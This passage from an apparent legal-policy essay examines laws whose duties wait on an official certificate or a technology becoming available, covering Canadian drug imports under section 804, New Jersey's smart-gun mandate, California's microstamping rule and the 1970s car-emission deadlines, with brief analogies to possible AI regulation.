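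Sessions cited a much larger figure from congressional researchers, who estimated that Americans would have saved $59.7 billion in 2004 by buying all their brand-name drugs at Canadian prices. That estimate is more a measure of the price gap than a forecast, since Canada could not have supplied the whole American market. But Congress had not defined a "significant" reduction, so a Secretary could decide that even the department's low estimate did or did not qualify.

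The official view had changed little by 2018. That year, Secretary Alex Azar called imports a "gimmick" and said they would have no meaningful effect on prices, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Pharm. Research & Manufacturers of Am. v. Dep't of Health & Human Servs* (2023).

### Two attempts to force a decision

In December 2003 Vermont asked the FDA to let the state employees' health plan organise orders from Canadian pharmacies. The FDA refused, and Vermont sued. It argued that Congress had violated the nondelegation doctrine by giving the Secretary "unbridled discretion" over whether section 804 would ever take effect, which amounted to letting him decide what the law was. Vermont wanted the court to strike out only the certification clause, so that the rest of the section would take effect.

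Sessions rejected every step of this argument. The Secretary had to consider safety and cost, and the Supreme Court had upheld statutes with less guidance, such as one that told an agency to license broadcasters in the public interest. The law's conditional form was also valid, because Congress may specify the facts on which a law depends and leave an agency to find them. Even if the certification clause had been invalid, Vermont would not have benefited, because Congress had plainly not wanted imports without a certificate and the whole section would have fallen with the clause. People who want a dormant duty to start will usually face the same risk of losing the duty if they attack its trigger.

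Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted imports for its residents and its own government. It asked Judge Williams to order Michael Leavitt, Thompson's successor, to certify, and to review his failure to do so, but it did not make the delegation argument. It also argued that the government had already certified in practice by letting so many people import medicine illegally. Williams replied that a decision not to enforce a ban is not a certificate. He held that courts can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires, and that Congress had neither ordered the Secretary to certify nor set a date for a decision. He added that even if certifying had been a duty, he would have had no "meaningful standard" for reviewing it, because Congress had not explained how to measure safety or savings.

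That second ground is hard to reconcile with the Vermont ruling. Sessions thought the two conditions gave the Secretary "clear guidance", while Williams thought they gave courts no standard to apply. Current doctrine may allow both conclusions, since the intelligible principle test requires so little. But together they make the Secretary's power constitutional because Congress limited it and unreviewable because the limits are too vague for a court to apply. A judge who shared Justice Gorsuch's stricter view of delegation might not accept both.

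Williams had a stronger argument about the missing duty. The tariff law in Field v. Clark required the President to act once he found that the condition was met. Section 804 takes effect "only if" the Secretary certifies. This prevents him from certifying without the two findings but does not require him to make them, so he could lawfully do nothing even if he privately believed that imports were safe.

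### The certificate of September 2020

President Trump had promised drug imports in his 2016 campaign, and in July 2020 he ordered the health department to finish a rule allowing them. On 23 September, six weeks before the next election, Azar certified both conditions. Political pressure probably explains much of his change of mind, but the scheme had also changed. Under the rule, which the FDA (2020) published a week later, states and Indian tribes would propose import programmes for the agency to approve one at a time. Only three companies would handle each drug: the manufacturer, a Canadian seller that bought directly from it, and an American importer. The drugs would need testing and American labels before they went on sale.

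Azar limited his certificate to imports under this rule, so it did not cover personal imports. A programme could not begin until its sponsor showed that it met both statutory conditions, so he was in effect certifying that the FDA would approve only programmes that met them. That makes his safety finding almost true by definition. His cost finding is harder to defend, because the FDA wrote in the rule that it was "unable to estimate the cost savings". It did not know which drugs the states would import, or how much cheaper they would be.

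Azar's limited certification was also open to challenge. Government lawyers had told Sessions in 2005 that section 804 did not allow a partial certificate, and he did not rule on the question. Both he and Williams had held that the certification clause governs the whole section, so a strict judge might have decided that Azar could not bring only part of it into effect.

The detailed procedure for stopping imports expired unused. The Secretary could invoke it only between 12 and 18 months after the regulations took effect on 30 November 2020, and only on evidence from after that date. The period ended in May 2022, when there had been no imports to provide evidence. The FDA can still revoke its approval of an individual programme.

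### The industry's suit

PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group, sued with other organisations in November 2020. It asked the court to set aside the certificate and the rule, arguing that there was no sign of lower costs for patients and that the rule violated manufacturers' right to free speech (PhRMA, 2020).

Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed the case in February 2023 without deciding any of this. He held that the organisations had no standing to sue because neither they nor their members faced a concrete risk of harm. The FDA had not yet approved a programme, and it could reject a proposal even if the state met every requirement. The industry's challenge to the certificate thus failed, as had the earlier suits by Vermont and Montgomery County to obtain one.

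If the agency under an AI law still had to make a decision about each developer after issuing its certificate, a court might dismiss early challenges, as Kelly did, and the trigger's validity could remain uncertain for years.

### Approved programmes without drugs

The FDA authorised Florida's programme in January 2024 and Colorado's in June 2026. Allen (2026) reported in *‘Go to Canada’* that neither state had imported any drugs by late October 2026.

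Florida had applied in November 2020 and sued the FDA in 2022 over what its governor called a "reckless delay". According to KFF Health News' *Florida Gov. DeSantis’ Canadian Drug Import Plan Goes Nowhere After FDA Approval*, by November 2024 the state had paid LifeScience Logistics $50 million to set up a warehouse for the drugs. Azar has chaired the company's board since 2022. An authorisation ends if no shipment enters within a year, so the FDA has had to keep extending Florida's. The FDA's *Letter of Fourth Authorization Extension for Florida’s Section 804 Importation Program* (2026) gave the state until 6 November 2026.

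The states' main difficulty is finding a seller. Under section 804, manufacturers must provide testing information and let importers use the American label, but Congress did not require them to sell any drugs. Colorado reported in December 2023 that it could not find a willing manufacturer, and complained that the federal rule was written as if states would not need to negotiate with manufacturers, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The short supply chain that helped Azar certify "no additional risk" also lets manufacturers effectively block imports. The Canadian seller must buy directly from the manufacturer, so a state cannot get around a refusal by using an independent Canadian wholesaler.

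Colorado now hopes to import 20 brand-name drugs and save patients about $46 million over three years. In Fierce Pharma's *After FDA sign-off, Colorado's drug import plan faces tough road ahead*, a PhRMA spokesperson said that state import programmes endangered public health and that no evidence showed they saved money. He attributed Florida's trouble partly to Canadian manufacturers declining to take part because they wanted to protect Canada's supply.

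The Canadian government also opposed the scheme from the start. In a letter quoted by The Hospitalist, it told the FDA that Canada's market and factories were too small to serve both countries. After the American rule came out, Canada restricted bulk exports, and in November 2021 it made the restrictions permanent. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, a licensed company may not send drugs meant for Canadians abroad unless it has reasonable grounds to believe that this will not cause or worsen a shortage. Imports therefore depended on Canada's cooperation as well as the American official's finding that Congress required, and Canada had no reason to cooperate.

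The government has tolerated small personal drug imports since 2003, even without certification, and Allen cites a 2020 study which found that 2.3 million Americans regularly bought medicine abroad. These imports lack the testing and tracking that the state programmes would provide. By refusing to certify a regulated route, the secretaries may have left more people using an unregulated one, but the test in section 804 did not require them to compare the two.

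### A certifier who does not act

Congress set no deadline for the Secretary to decide. A deadline would have let Vermont or Montgomery County ask a judge to order a decision, though not to dictate the outcome. Given the department's 2004 report, the Secretary would probably have refused to certify, but would have had to give reasons. A clearer standard would have let a court review those reasons.

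The lack of a default start date mattered more. If Congress had provided that imports would begin in 2006 unless the Secretary certified a serious risk, the secretaries' hesitation would have let the law take effect. A backstop date in an AI law would work the same way. Without one, inaction under the invented audit law would leave developers free to release models without audits, whereas inaction under section 804 kept a ban in place.

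The wording of the standard also encouraged delay. Any new supply route might admit some counterfeit or spoiled drugs, so a cautious official can always find that "no additional risk" is unmet. Officials also have a personal reason for caution, because they are more likely to be blamed for a death caused by an imported drug than for one that certification would have prevented. An AI certifier who had to find that a model was dangerous "beyond doubt" could likewise always ask for one more test. A better standard would state how much evidence is enough and require the certifier to consider the harm that waiting could cause.

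Sessions doubted that Congress wanted imports to begin, as the discussion so far has assumed. When Congress rewrote the law in 2003, it knew that secretaries had declined to certify for three years, yet it kept the test almost unchanged and set no deadline. He found it hard not to conclude that Congress expected the import provisions "would never be implemented". The bill could win votes from members who distrusted imports, because the health department could block them, and from members who wanted to be seen to support cheaper drugs.

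There is some evidence against this reading. Congress arguably made the test easier when it replaced "demonstrate" with "certify", and it ordered a study of imports within a year. Writing a long procedure for stopping imports would also have been wasted effort if nobody expected them to start. Probably some members wanted the law to work and others voted for it because they expected it to fail. A legislature is entitled to give an official a veto, but it should do so openly, by writing that the Secretary "may" allow imports if he thinks them worth the risk. Voters would then know that the law depended on his judgment and could blame him, or the President who appointed him, when no imports were allowed.

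## Smart guns and microstamping: duties that waited for a technology

Health secretaries kept drug imports from starting by withholding a certificate. Gun laws passed in New Jersey in 2002 and California in 2007 gave the gun industry a similar power. Each law created a duty that would begin once a new technology became available, and the makers and dealers it would burden could influence whether the technology became available.

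### One gun in any state

New Jersey's legislators wanted handguns that fire only for their owners, so that a child or thief who picked one up could not use it. The state had already set aside $1 million for research into these "personalized" handguns, usually called smart guns. In the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, which became law on 23 December 2002, they declared that they were "fostering the development of personalized handguns by firearms manufacturers". Their method was to promise a ban on the alternatives:

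1. From June 2003, the attorney general reports every six months on whether personalised handguns are available.
2. They count as available once one manufacturer has delivered one production model, as opposed to a prototype, to one licensed dealer in New Jersey or any other state.
3. At the start of the 24th month after a positive report, the attorney general orders the state police to list the approved guns, which they must do within six months.
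4. At the start of the sixth month after the list comes out, dealers may sell only personalised handguns and antiques.

The lead time was therefore two and a half to three years. To qualify, a gun needed built-in technology that let only "an authorized or recognized user" fire it and that nobody could readily deactivate. It also had to be as reliable as the manufacturer's ordinary handguns. The ban exempted soldiers and sanctioned shooting competitions. Police officers, unlike private buyers, would also be exempt until a seven-member commission, made up almost entirely of law enforcement officials, decided that smart guns were good enough for police work.

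The main condition is about as factual as a trigger can be, which would help it survive a nondelegation challenge. But one delivery to one dealer is very little evidence that smart guns can replace every other handgun. The legislature set no conditions on the gun's price or on whether anyone else made one, and it wrote no revocation rule. If the police had later removed the only approved gun from the list, the law, read literally, would have barred dealers from selling any handguns except antiques.

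### The wristwatch pistol

The German company Armatix brought its iP1, a .22-calibre pistol, to the American market in 2014. The gun fires only within 10 inches of a matching wristwatch that contains a radio chip. Early that year the Oak Tree Gun Club, near Los Angeles, offered it for sale, then denied any connection with it after an outcry from gun owners. In the spring Andy Raymond announced that his shop in Rockville, Maryland, would stock the gun, but he dropped the plan almost at once after callers threatened his life and his business. A delivery in any state could start New Jersey's ban, so gun owners who opposed the ban had a reason to stop a sale in Maryland.

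*New Jersey won't be selling smart guns exclusively, attorney general says* (2014) reports that the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, sued in May 2014 to make the state's acting attorney general, John Hoffman, publish a report on whether smart guns were available. Brady could point to a specific duty because the legislature had set dates for these reports. Montgomery County had no such duty to point to when it tried to force a decision on drug imports.

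In the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014), published in November, Hoffman found that the iP1 did not meet the definition, which was not the answer Brady wanted. His reason was that anyone could fire the pistol while the watch was within 10 inches. A thief could take the watch as well, or grab the pistol and fire it close to the owner's wrist. Hoffman did not examine the gun's reliability, since its design had already disqualified it.

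This reading is defensible but strict. The legislature had listed radio frequency tagging among the technologies that could qualify, and such a system recognises the tag, whoever is holding the gun. A tag that worked only at one inch would be harder to misuse, but a thief could still steal it, so it is difficult to see which radio-tagged gun would satisfy Hoffman. A positive report would have committed the state to banning the sale of nearly every existing handgun within three years, which may have encouraged him to read the definition narrowly.

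### Did the trigger keep smart guns off the market?

Supporters of smart guns came to believe that the law had held back the technology that would trigger its requirements. Loretta Weinberg, the law's sponsor, offered in 2014 to seek its repeal if the National Rifle Association (NRA) would stop obstructing smart guns.

The threats against Raymond are good evidence that the trigger deterred dealers. The evidence that it deterred developers is weaker. Armatix released the iP1 although the law had been in force for more than a decade. After Hoffman's finding, it planned a second pistol, the iP9, with a fingerprint reader. NRA-ILA (2016), the NRA's lobbying arm, pointed out that the iP9 might start the ban. If Armatix had feared the trigger, it would have kept using a wristwatch to unlock its pistols.

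Armatix specialised in smart guns, so it had little to lose from a ban on other handguns. A large conventional maker would have risked its whole New Jersey handgun business by delivering a single smart gun. The trigger therefore probably deterred the most experienced manufacturers more than anyone else.

Manufacturers also had an older reason to avoid smart guns. In March 2000, almost three years before New Jersey passed its law, Smith & Wesson signed an agreement with the Clinton administration that included a promise to develop them. Gun owners boycotted the company, and its sales fell sharply. Other manufacturers could see that they might face a boycott too, even if no state had a contingent mandate.

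Hoffman's finding provides a rough test of these explanations. After November 2014 a dealer could sell the iP1 without starting the ban, yet the gun still found few buyers. It was expensive for a .22, and in 2017 a hacker showed that he could fire it without the watch by holding cheap magnets against it. New Jersey repealed the ban in 2019, but Biofire, a Colorado company, did not announce its smart gun until 2023. An earlier launch would have been stronger evidence that the trigger had held smart guns back, though a new gun takes years to develop. The trigger probably delayed the first sales, but price, poor technology and customers' hostility would have held smart guns back even without it.

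NRA-ILA (2023) calls the repeal a tacit admission of "abject failure". The replacement law is still contingent, but the first approved gun triggers much weaker duties. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101*, a state commission sets performance standards and keeps a roster of personalised handguns that meet them. Each dealer must then offer at least one gun from the roster, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*. Dealers may go on selling every other kind, so a manufacturer that develops a smart gun no longer puts sales of ordinary pistols at risk. Giffords, a gun-control group, reports in *Smart Guns in New Jersey* that a first violation costs up to $500 and a third can bring a six-month licence suspension.

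O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger for AI would have the same weakness as New Jersey's first law. AI developers are among the companies best placed to build the cheap, accurate test that would start the duty, but a developer that built one would bring the duty on itself and its competitors. The government could avoid relying on developers by paying an independent laboratory to build the test.

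### California's patent condition

Under California's Unsafe Handgun Act of 1999, the state's Department of Justice tests new handguns and keeps a roster of models that dealers may sell. In 2007 the legislature added a microstamping requirement for semiautomatic pistols. Characters engraved in at least two places inside the pistol would stamp its make, model and serial number on each cartridge case when the pistol fired. Police could then identify a gun from a spent case without recovering the gun itself.

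The requirement was to take effect on 1 January 2010 if the department certified that the technology was "available to more than one manufacturer unencumbered by any patent restrictions". Justice Chin wrote in his concurring opinion in the California Supreme Court's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018) that legislators worried about creating a monopoly because one company held the patent. A member of the company's board had promised a free licence for pistols sold to civilians, and the bill's author added the condition so that the department would check this.

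Opponents could cheaply influence whether this condition was met. A patent lapses if nobody pays its maintenance fees, and federal rules let anyone pay them on the owner's behalf. The Calguns Foundation, a California gun-rights group, paid a $555 fee to keep the microstamping patent in force. Its chairman, Gene Hoffman, told *The New York Times* in 2012 that this was a lot cheaper than going to court. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, still objected in a reply to the newspaper that June that microstamping was "patented" and "sole-sourced" (NSSF, 2012).

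The department issued its certificate on 17 May 2013, more than three years after the intended start. It is unclear how much of that delay Calguns caused. The patent holder had promised the free licence in 2007, so the department might have been able to certify much earlier, and it gave no reasons in the certificate beyond a review of "known and available patent restrictions". Still, the legislature had made a public safety duty depend on a private property right that an opponent could extend by paying about as much as a pistol costs. A drafter worried about patents could require the owner to grant a binding licence before the bill passes, or let the state buy one.

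The California Department of Justice's *Certification of Microstamping Technology* (2013) put the microstamping requirement into "immediate effect". Pistols already on the roster could stay there without microstamps. The certificate covered only patents. It did not establish that anyone could mass-produce a compliant pistol, as the state's lawyers later conceded before the California Supreme Court.

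### Makers stay away

Manufacturers responded by not submitting new semiautomatic models. In a statement quoted by NRA-ILA (2018), Smith & Wesson said it would not use microstamping, calling the technology unreliable, "cost prohibitive" and unproven as an aid to solving crimes. Ruger also stopped selling new models in the state. Federal judge Cormac Carney found in 2023 that no manufacturer anywhere had adopted microstamping and that the roster had gained no new semiautomatic model since May 2013, according to Bearing Arms' *Federal judge issues injunction against CA microstamping requirement* (2023).

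The exemption for listed pistols limited what companies lost by this refusal, because they could keep selling older models to Californians while they fought the law. For ten years no company complied, even though the first to do so could have become the only seller of new models in the country's most populous state.

It is harder to settle whether gun makers couldn't comply or wouldn't. Two imprints are more difficult than one because the firing pin strikes the cartridge in one spot, so another part has to make the second mark. In 2020 the legislature reduced the requirement to one imprint, effective July 2022, and still no microstamped pistol appeared, which suggests the second imprint was not the only obstacle. But the same amendment required the department to remove three older pistols from the roster for each new one it added, which gave makers another reason not to submit new pistols.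 A company that complied would also have shown legislators in other states that they could demand the same, and it might have faced a boycott like Smith & Wesson's in 2000.

### The ruling on impossibility

The National Shooting Sports Foundation sued in 2014, arguing that no manufacturer could produce a pistol that stamped legible characters from two places. It relied on an 1872 provision of California's Civil Code, "The law never requires impossibilities." The trial court dismissed the suit, an appeals court revived it, and the California Supreme Court rejected it in June 2018.

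The case ended before any evidence was heard, so the judges assumed that compliance was impossible. Justice Liu, writing for six of the seven justices, held that the requirement stood anyway. Courts can use the impossibility maxim to interpret a statute, and have excused people the legislature probably did not mean to cover, such as a plaintiff who could not possibly have filed in time. But they cannot use it to invalidate a later statute. Liu added that once the department had issued its certificate, courts also could not "independently carve out exceptions for impossibility."

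Chin agreed with the result but objected to that addition. The certificate concerned patents, so the department had never considered whether anyone could comply, and he saw no reason why it should stop a court from considering that question later. Chin is right, because the majority used a finding about patents to close off a dispute about whether compliance was possible, while saying that it took no view on whether the certificate had dealt with impossibility.

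The court left open a constitutional challenge and a petition against the certificate itself. Larry Keane, the trade association's lawyer, told the Star Tribune that the judges had misunderstood the suit, which sought only to pause enforcement until the technology existed. The state's lawyers answered that legislators often pass laws to force an industry to innovate. Such laws have worked for other products, most famously cars, so environmental lawyers had a stake in the outcome. *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature’s Authority*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, defended the ruling as protecting technology-forcing statutes in general.

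Forcing an industry to innovate is a reasonable aim, but it fits badly with wording that suggests the duty will wait until the technology is "available", which a reader could easily take to mean that somebody sells a working product. In the hypothetical AI law, certifying that auditing firms may legally operate would not show that any of them had qualified staff. The legislature should require the certifier to find that developers can comply if it wants the duty to wait until then, or set a date if it wants to put pressure on them sooner.

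### A second attempt, in stages

The constitutional challenge was more successful. In *Boland v. Bonta* (2023), Judge Carney of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California temporarily blocked the microstamping requirement and two other roster rules in March 2023 because he thought all three probably violated the Second Amendment. The other two rules required an indicator that shows whether a handgun is loaded and a device that stops it firing in certain conditions, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law Requiring Certain Safety Features for Handguns* (2023). The federal appeals court put those two rules back in force during the appeal but left the microstamping requirement blocked.

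Six months after Carney's order, California enacted SB 452, which removed microstamping from the roster law and made it a separate duty on dealers. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* gives the timetable for the new duty.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 1 March 2025 | The department investigates whether microstamping components are technologically viable |
| By 1 September 2025 | If they are, it publishes performance standards for them |
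| By 1 January 2026 | It starts accepting licence applications from companies that produce them |
| By 1 July 2026 | It gives grants or contracts to at least one licensed producer, to bring components to market at a reasonable cost |
| By 1 July 2027 | It decides whether components are available at commercially reasonable prices, and whether microstamping pistols are readily available to buy |
| From 1 January 2028 | If it has found both viability and availability, dealers may sell new semiautomatic pistols only if they are certified as microstamping-enabled |

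The sales ban will apply to pistols that a factory makes, or a dealer receives, on or after the last date. The department made the first finding on 18 July 2025, reporting that engraved firing pins can imprint a unique code on spent cases.

This version corrects several faults of the old one. The department must now find that the technology works and that people can buy it, whereas before it only had to check for patents. Components must pass tests at a state-certified laboratory. Most importantly, a dealer or gunsmith can fit the engraved pin, and the state can pay someone outside the gun industry to make it, so pistol makers can no longer prevent the duty from starting merely by declining to build compliant models.

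An AI statute could use similar stages. The certifier might first find that a test for a dangerous capability gives consistent results, then license laboratories to run it, and finally decide whether they have enough capacity to serve every frontier developer. Each finding would give developers more warning, but the process could also stop at any stage. It could stop in California, where the law sets no fallback date for the duty to begin if the department finds in 2027 that components are not available.

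Smith & Wesson has meanwhile returned, with 20 of the 25 semiautomatic models that the state added to the roster on 3 September 2026. Two others are Biofire smart guns, according to the California Rifle & Pistol Association's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026). The association, a plaintiff in the case, credits the court order alone and warns that the roster would freeze again without it. This is doubtful with respect to microstamping, because SB 452 removed that requirement from the roster law. The return of so many models does show that the old rule had kept them out, rather than a lack of interest in California.

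### What the viability finding covers

New Jersey reached the same conclusion a year before California did, under a separate 2022 microstamping law. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024), state officials had to decide whether existing technology could consistently leave "a readily associable mark" on a cartridge case, including after sustained firing. The state ran live-fire tests and certified that it could. The attorney general then urged manufacturers to adopt the technology in his office's *AG Platkin Finds Microstamping Technology Viable for Use in Commercial Firearms*.

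A federal review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was much less encouraging. NIST sent it to the chairman of the House science committee in a seven-page letter on 12 August 2026. NIST ran no tests of its own and relied on existing studies, including the positive ones from the two states. Cat Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, an article on a gun enthusiasts' site, gives a detailed account.

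Some researchers had recorded legible codes after as many as 2,500 rounds. But legibility varied with the model of gun, the shape of the firing pin and the ammunition, and gunpowder residue could fill the engraving. Lacquered cartridge cases gave worse results. The studies used few observers and tested stamps from only one manufacturer, and nobody had run a large independent trial in which examiners read codes without knowing the answers. NIST wrote that these limits "currently preclude reliable estimates for error rates under real-world conditions".

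According to the letter, a gun owner can also evade microstamping by removing the code with a sharpening stone or small file, which leaves the gun able to fire, or by replacing the pin with an unmarked one. NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) also quotes the point that criminals mostly get guns by theft, on the street or from friends and family, so a code that identifies the first buyer may not identify the shooter.

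Gun-rights writers have sometimes overstated how decisive the review was. Pew Pew Tactical reported that NIST had concluded that microstamping does not produce repeatable, legible codes, but the sentence it quoted from the letter mentions only "significant disagreement" about viability. Microstamping can be useful even though it is easy to evade, just as police still find fingerprints even though criminals can wear gloves. A code that identifies only the first buyer still gives investigators a starting point.

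The state findings and the NIST letter are compatible because they cover different questions. California's legislature asked only whether an engraved pin can stamp a readable code, and the studies indicate that it can. NIST's doubts about how often investigators could read codes from real crime scenes, and how many criminals would file them off, are well founded because nobody has the data. A court reviewing the certificate would probably consider only the department's answer to the legislature's question, so the duty could lawfully start before anyone knows how useful microstamping is in practice.

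The drug import law had the opposite fault of requiring too much. A legislature waiting for a way to label AI-generated images could easily repeat California's choice. If the statute required only that developers be able to embed a hidden mark, the certifier might truthfully certify a mark that disappears when someone crops the picture. The statute should specify which changes to the image, such as cropping, the mark has to survive.

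By July 2027 California's department must also decide what counts as a commercially reasonable price. The estimates in the NIST letter differ widely. Todd Lizotte, a co-inventor of microstamping, puts the cost at $3 to $10 a gun in high-volume production, while industry representatives expect consumer prices to rise by more than $200. Both have an interest in the answer, and so does the department, because SB 452 makes it responsible for funding the supply whose price it will assess. An outside audit of the producers' actual costs would make the department's finding easier to trust, and the grants could require producers to share their financial records.

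## Car emissions and train control: fixed deadlines that could be postponed

In the Clean Air Amendments of 1970, Congress set a fixed date for carmakers to limit exhaust emissions, which would apply unless an official found that the technology did not exist. If officials did nothing, carmakers had to comply, whereas California's microstamping duty could not begin until officials found that the technology existed. In 2008, Congress also set a fixed date for railroads to install automatic braking. Firms missed both dates and Congress postponed them, but both requirements eventually became routine, unlike drug imports from Canada.

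### California's two-device rule

The carmakers' behaviour in the 1960s helps explain why Congress chose a date instead of a trigger, which California had already tried. Under California's law, new cars sold in the state would need exhaust controls about a year after a state board certified two devices. By early 1964 the board was testing four, all from outside suppliers.

A memo by Justice Department lawyers, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), later described what the carmakers did next. On 10 March, the day before the board was due to meet, the industry's trade association announced a target of fitting controls to 1967 models. Ford was privately preparing to fit them to 1966 models, but an internal paper recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". The board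 certified all four devices in June, and in August the carmakers said they would equip their 1966 models after all. About a year earlier, the industry had told board officials that a solution was probably seven to ten years away.

This trigger worked better than New Jersey's smart-gun law because suppliers who hoped to profit from the duty could start it. The certifier also wanted it to start. J. B. Askew, the board's chairman, testified that the board was not satisfied with the four devices and had approved them to make the carmakers install their own systems. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that a certifier only reports a fact. The approvals also left the suppliers with certified devices that no carmaker bought, so they had little reason to invest in another round of devices.

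In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that federal officials had encouraged the companies to cooperate on the problem. The parties settled that autumn without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The memo is therefore one side's account of a dispute that no court resolved on the merits.

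The settlement barred the companies from exchanging confidential research or agreeing to delay installation. It also barred them from telling regulators jointly whether they could meet a standard by a given date, unless the regulator had authorised it. Any government that sets a deadline would benefit from this last rule. In the 1973 hearings the companies gave quite different answers, which helped the regulator judge which claims to believe.

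### Ninety per cent by 1975

Earlier federal law had tied exhaust limits to what existing technology could achieve. In 1970 the U.S. Congress set targets that did not depend on existing technology. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. From the 1976 model year, they had to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxides than the average 1971 car.

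A manufacturer could ask the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend either deadline for one year. He had 60 days to decide, and he could agree only if he made four findings:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The manufacturers had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
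- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and any other information he had, did not indicate that the technology was available.

The Academy, a private body of scientists that advises the government, was to report on feasibility twice a year. It could not grant a suspension, but it could prevent one by reporting that the technology was available. Any suspension also had to come with interim limits as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account, so the manufacturers would still have a new duty during the extra year.

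### The refusal and the burden of proof

Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972 to postpone the 1975 limits, and on 12 May William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, refused them all. The limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and a car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles. The agency had data on about 500 test cars, of which one had met both limits and none had run for 50,000 miles.

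Ruckelshaus relied on a prediction instead. His staff multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford the factor was about 0.8, which meant that emissions would fall as the car aged, while the Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would pass with the agency's factor, finishing at 0.24 grams, but fail with the Academy's, finishing at 0.75 grams. General Motors (GM) had done little testing of the best type of catalytic converter, a device that burns off pollutants in the exhaust, so for its cars the staff calculated what a converter tested mainly on Fords would have removed.

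Four manufacturers challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, which sent it back to the agency in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (February 1973). Judge Leventhal rejected their claim that "available" meant available on the day they applied, so Ruckelshaus could count improvements that engineers would probably make during the lead time. The manufacturers had to produce their test data, but once the data showed failure, the agency had the burden of showing that its prediction of success was reliable. The court found that the agency had not adequately explained its assumptions or why it disagreed with the Academy, which had reported in January 1972 that the technology was "not available at this time".

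This was a large concession to the manufacturers, because the statute required the applicant to establish unavailability. Leventhal justified it by comparing the two possible mistakes. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued for refusing a suspension because the agency could later correct a wrong refusal by relaxing the limits but could not easily take back a wrong suspension. Leventhal replied that a late relaxation would punish the company that had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If Ford retooled for the strict limits and the government then relaxed them to save a competitor, Ford would be left selling cars that cost more and drove worse. A wrong suspension would do little harm, since 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons than uncontrolled cars.

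His point about the leader is good and applies to any deadline that firms expect to be postponed. The comparison of harms is weaker because it counted only one year. Leventhal insisted that the 1976 date was absolute and that he was not supporting further delays, but each later request for a delay could use the same argument that one more year would do little damage.

Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but said he did not know enough about "deterioration factor adjustments, and the like" to judge the agency's statistics. He would have required a fairer hearing, with cross-examination, and left the science to experts. Judges reviewing a forecast about AI models would have the same difficulty judging the technical evidence.

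### Suspension, Chrysler and Honda

By the time of the new hearings in March 1973, six GM cars had completed 50,000 miles and three had met the limits. Ruckelshaus's staff now used only predictions in which they had 95% confidence. They estimated that GM could meet the standards with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. That came to 66% of the industry's sales, too little to satisfy demand.

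The deciding factor for Ruckelshaus was the risk of fitting a new device to ten million cars in a single year. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes testimony from GM vice president Earnest Starkman, who called a "complete stoppage of the entire production" conceivable. Two suppliers of catalyst parts also expected trouble, even though they stood to lose money from a delay. Ruckelshaus might have discounted such warnings if they had come only from carmakers.

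He granted the suspension on 11 April and turned it into a phase-in. California, which had about a tenth of national sales, got interim limits strict enough to require converters on all its new cars. The rest of the country got limits about half the 1974 levels, which most models could meet without converters.

Chrysler nearly failed the good-faith test. It had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it had passed over Engelhard, which made the best converter it had tested, for a supplier whose converter it had never tried on a car. This saved about $5 a car. Engelhard suspected that Chrysler was also punishing it for its testimony at the first hearings, in 1972, but Ruckelshaus could not determine whether that was true. He accepted Chrysler's good faith "with serious reservations". The deciding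 factor was that a finding against Chrysler could close the company in 1975 and put innocent employees out of work. The good-faith condition therefore put little pressure on a company of Chrysler's size.

Honda had already met the standard with its CVCC engine, which needs no converter. The engine ignites a small pocket of rich fuel mixture, which then ignites a leaner mixture that burns more cleanly. All the Honda vehicles that the EPA tested met the 1975 limits "with ease", and so did a Chevrolet Vega modified to use the system. But Ruckelshaus had to consider whether the industry could satisfy basic demand for new cars, and he found that the other manufacturers would need well over five years to convert their factories. Congress's deadline could therefore be postponed even though one company had complied, whereas New Jersey's handgun ban could have started when one manufacturer delivered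 one gun. Ruckelshaus added that if the American companies had begun work on such engines early in 1971, large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the standard. He called their slowness "disturbing and frustrating" but did not call it bad faith, because he was judging it with hindsight.

GM put converters on nearly all its American cars for the 1975 model year, including those sold where the interim limits did not require them, and production did not stop. This suggests that the danger was smaller than Starkman had made it sound. It doesn't prove that his warning was insincere, because the looser limits had given GM flexibility.

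### From 1975 to 1981

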